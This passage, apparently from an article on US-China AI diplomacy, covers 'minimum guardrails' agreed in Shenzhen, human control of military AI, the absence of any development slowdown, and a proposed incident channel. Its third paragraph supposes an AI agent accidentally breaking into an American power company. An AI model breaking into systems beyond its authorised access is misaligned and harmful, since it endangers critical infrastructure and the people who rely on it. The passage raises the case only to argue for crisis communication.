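Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). One of them concerns military use. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. The article also cites a Chinese account in which Xi called on both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

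Neither government has accepted a slowdown. CBS News reports that Trump refused in September to put "brakes" on AI. Xi's reported remarks in Shenzhen concern control over AI, not the speed of its development. The United States tightened its limits on chip exports just before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said afterwards that it would keep restricting sales. The two leaders have not announced any limits on training, compute or research, or any right to inspect each other's data centres.

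The incident channel could be useful before any limit exists. If one of China's AI agents broke into an American power company by accident, for example, Chinese officials could say so before anyone in Washington took it for an attack. Under a future pause, officials could also use it to ask about a suspicious finding before restarting development over a false alarm.

Scher and colleagues say governments don't yet have the political will for their agreement, and propose building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. The September plans would resemble an early stage if the two sides settle how the channel will work. They may have another chance at the G20 summit in Miami, which Xi plans to attend.
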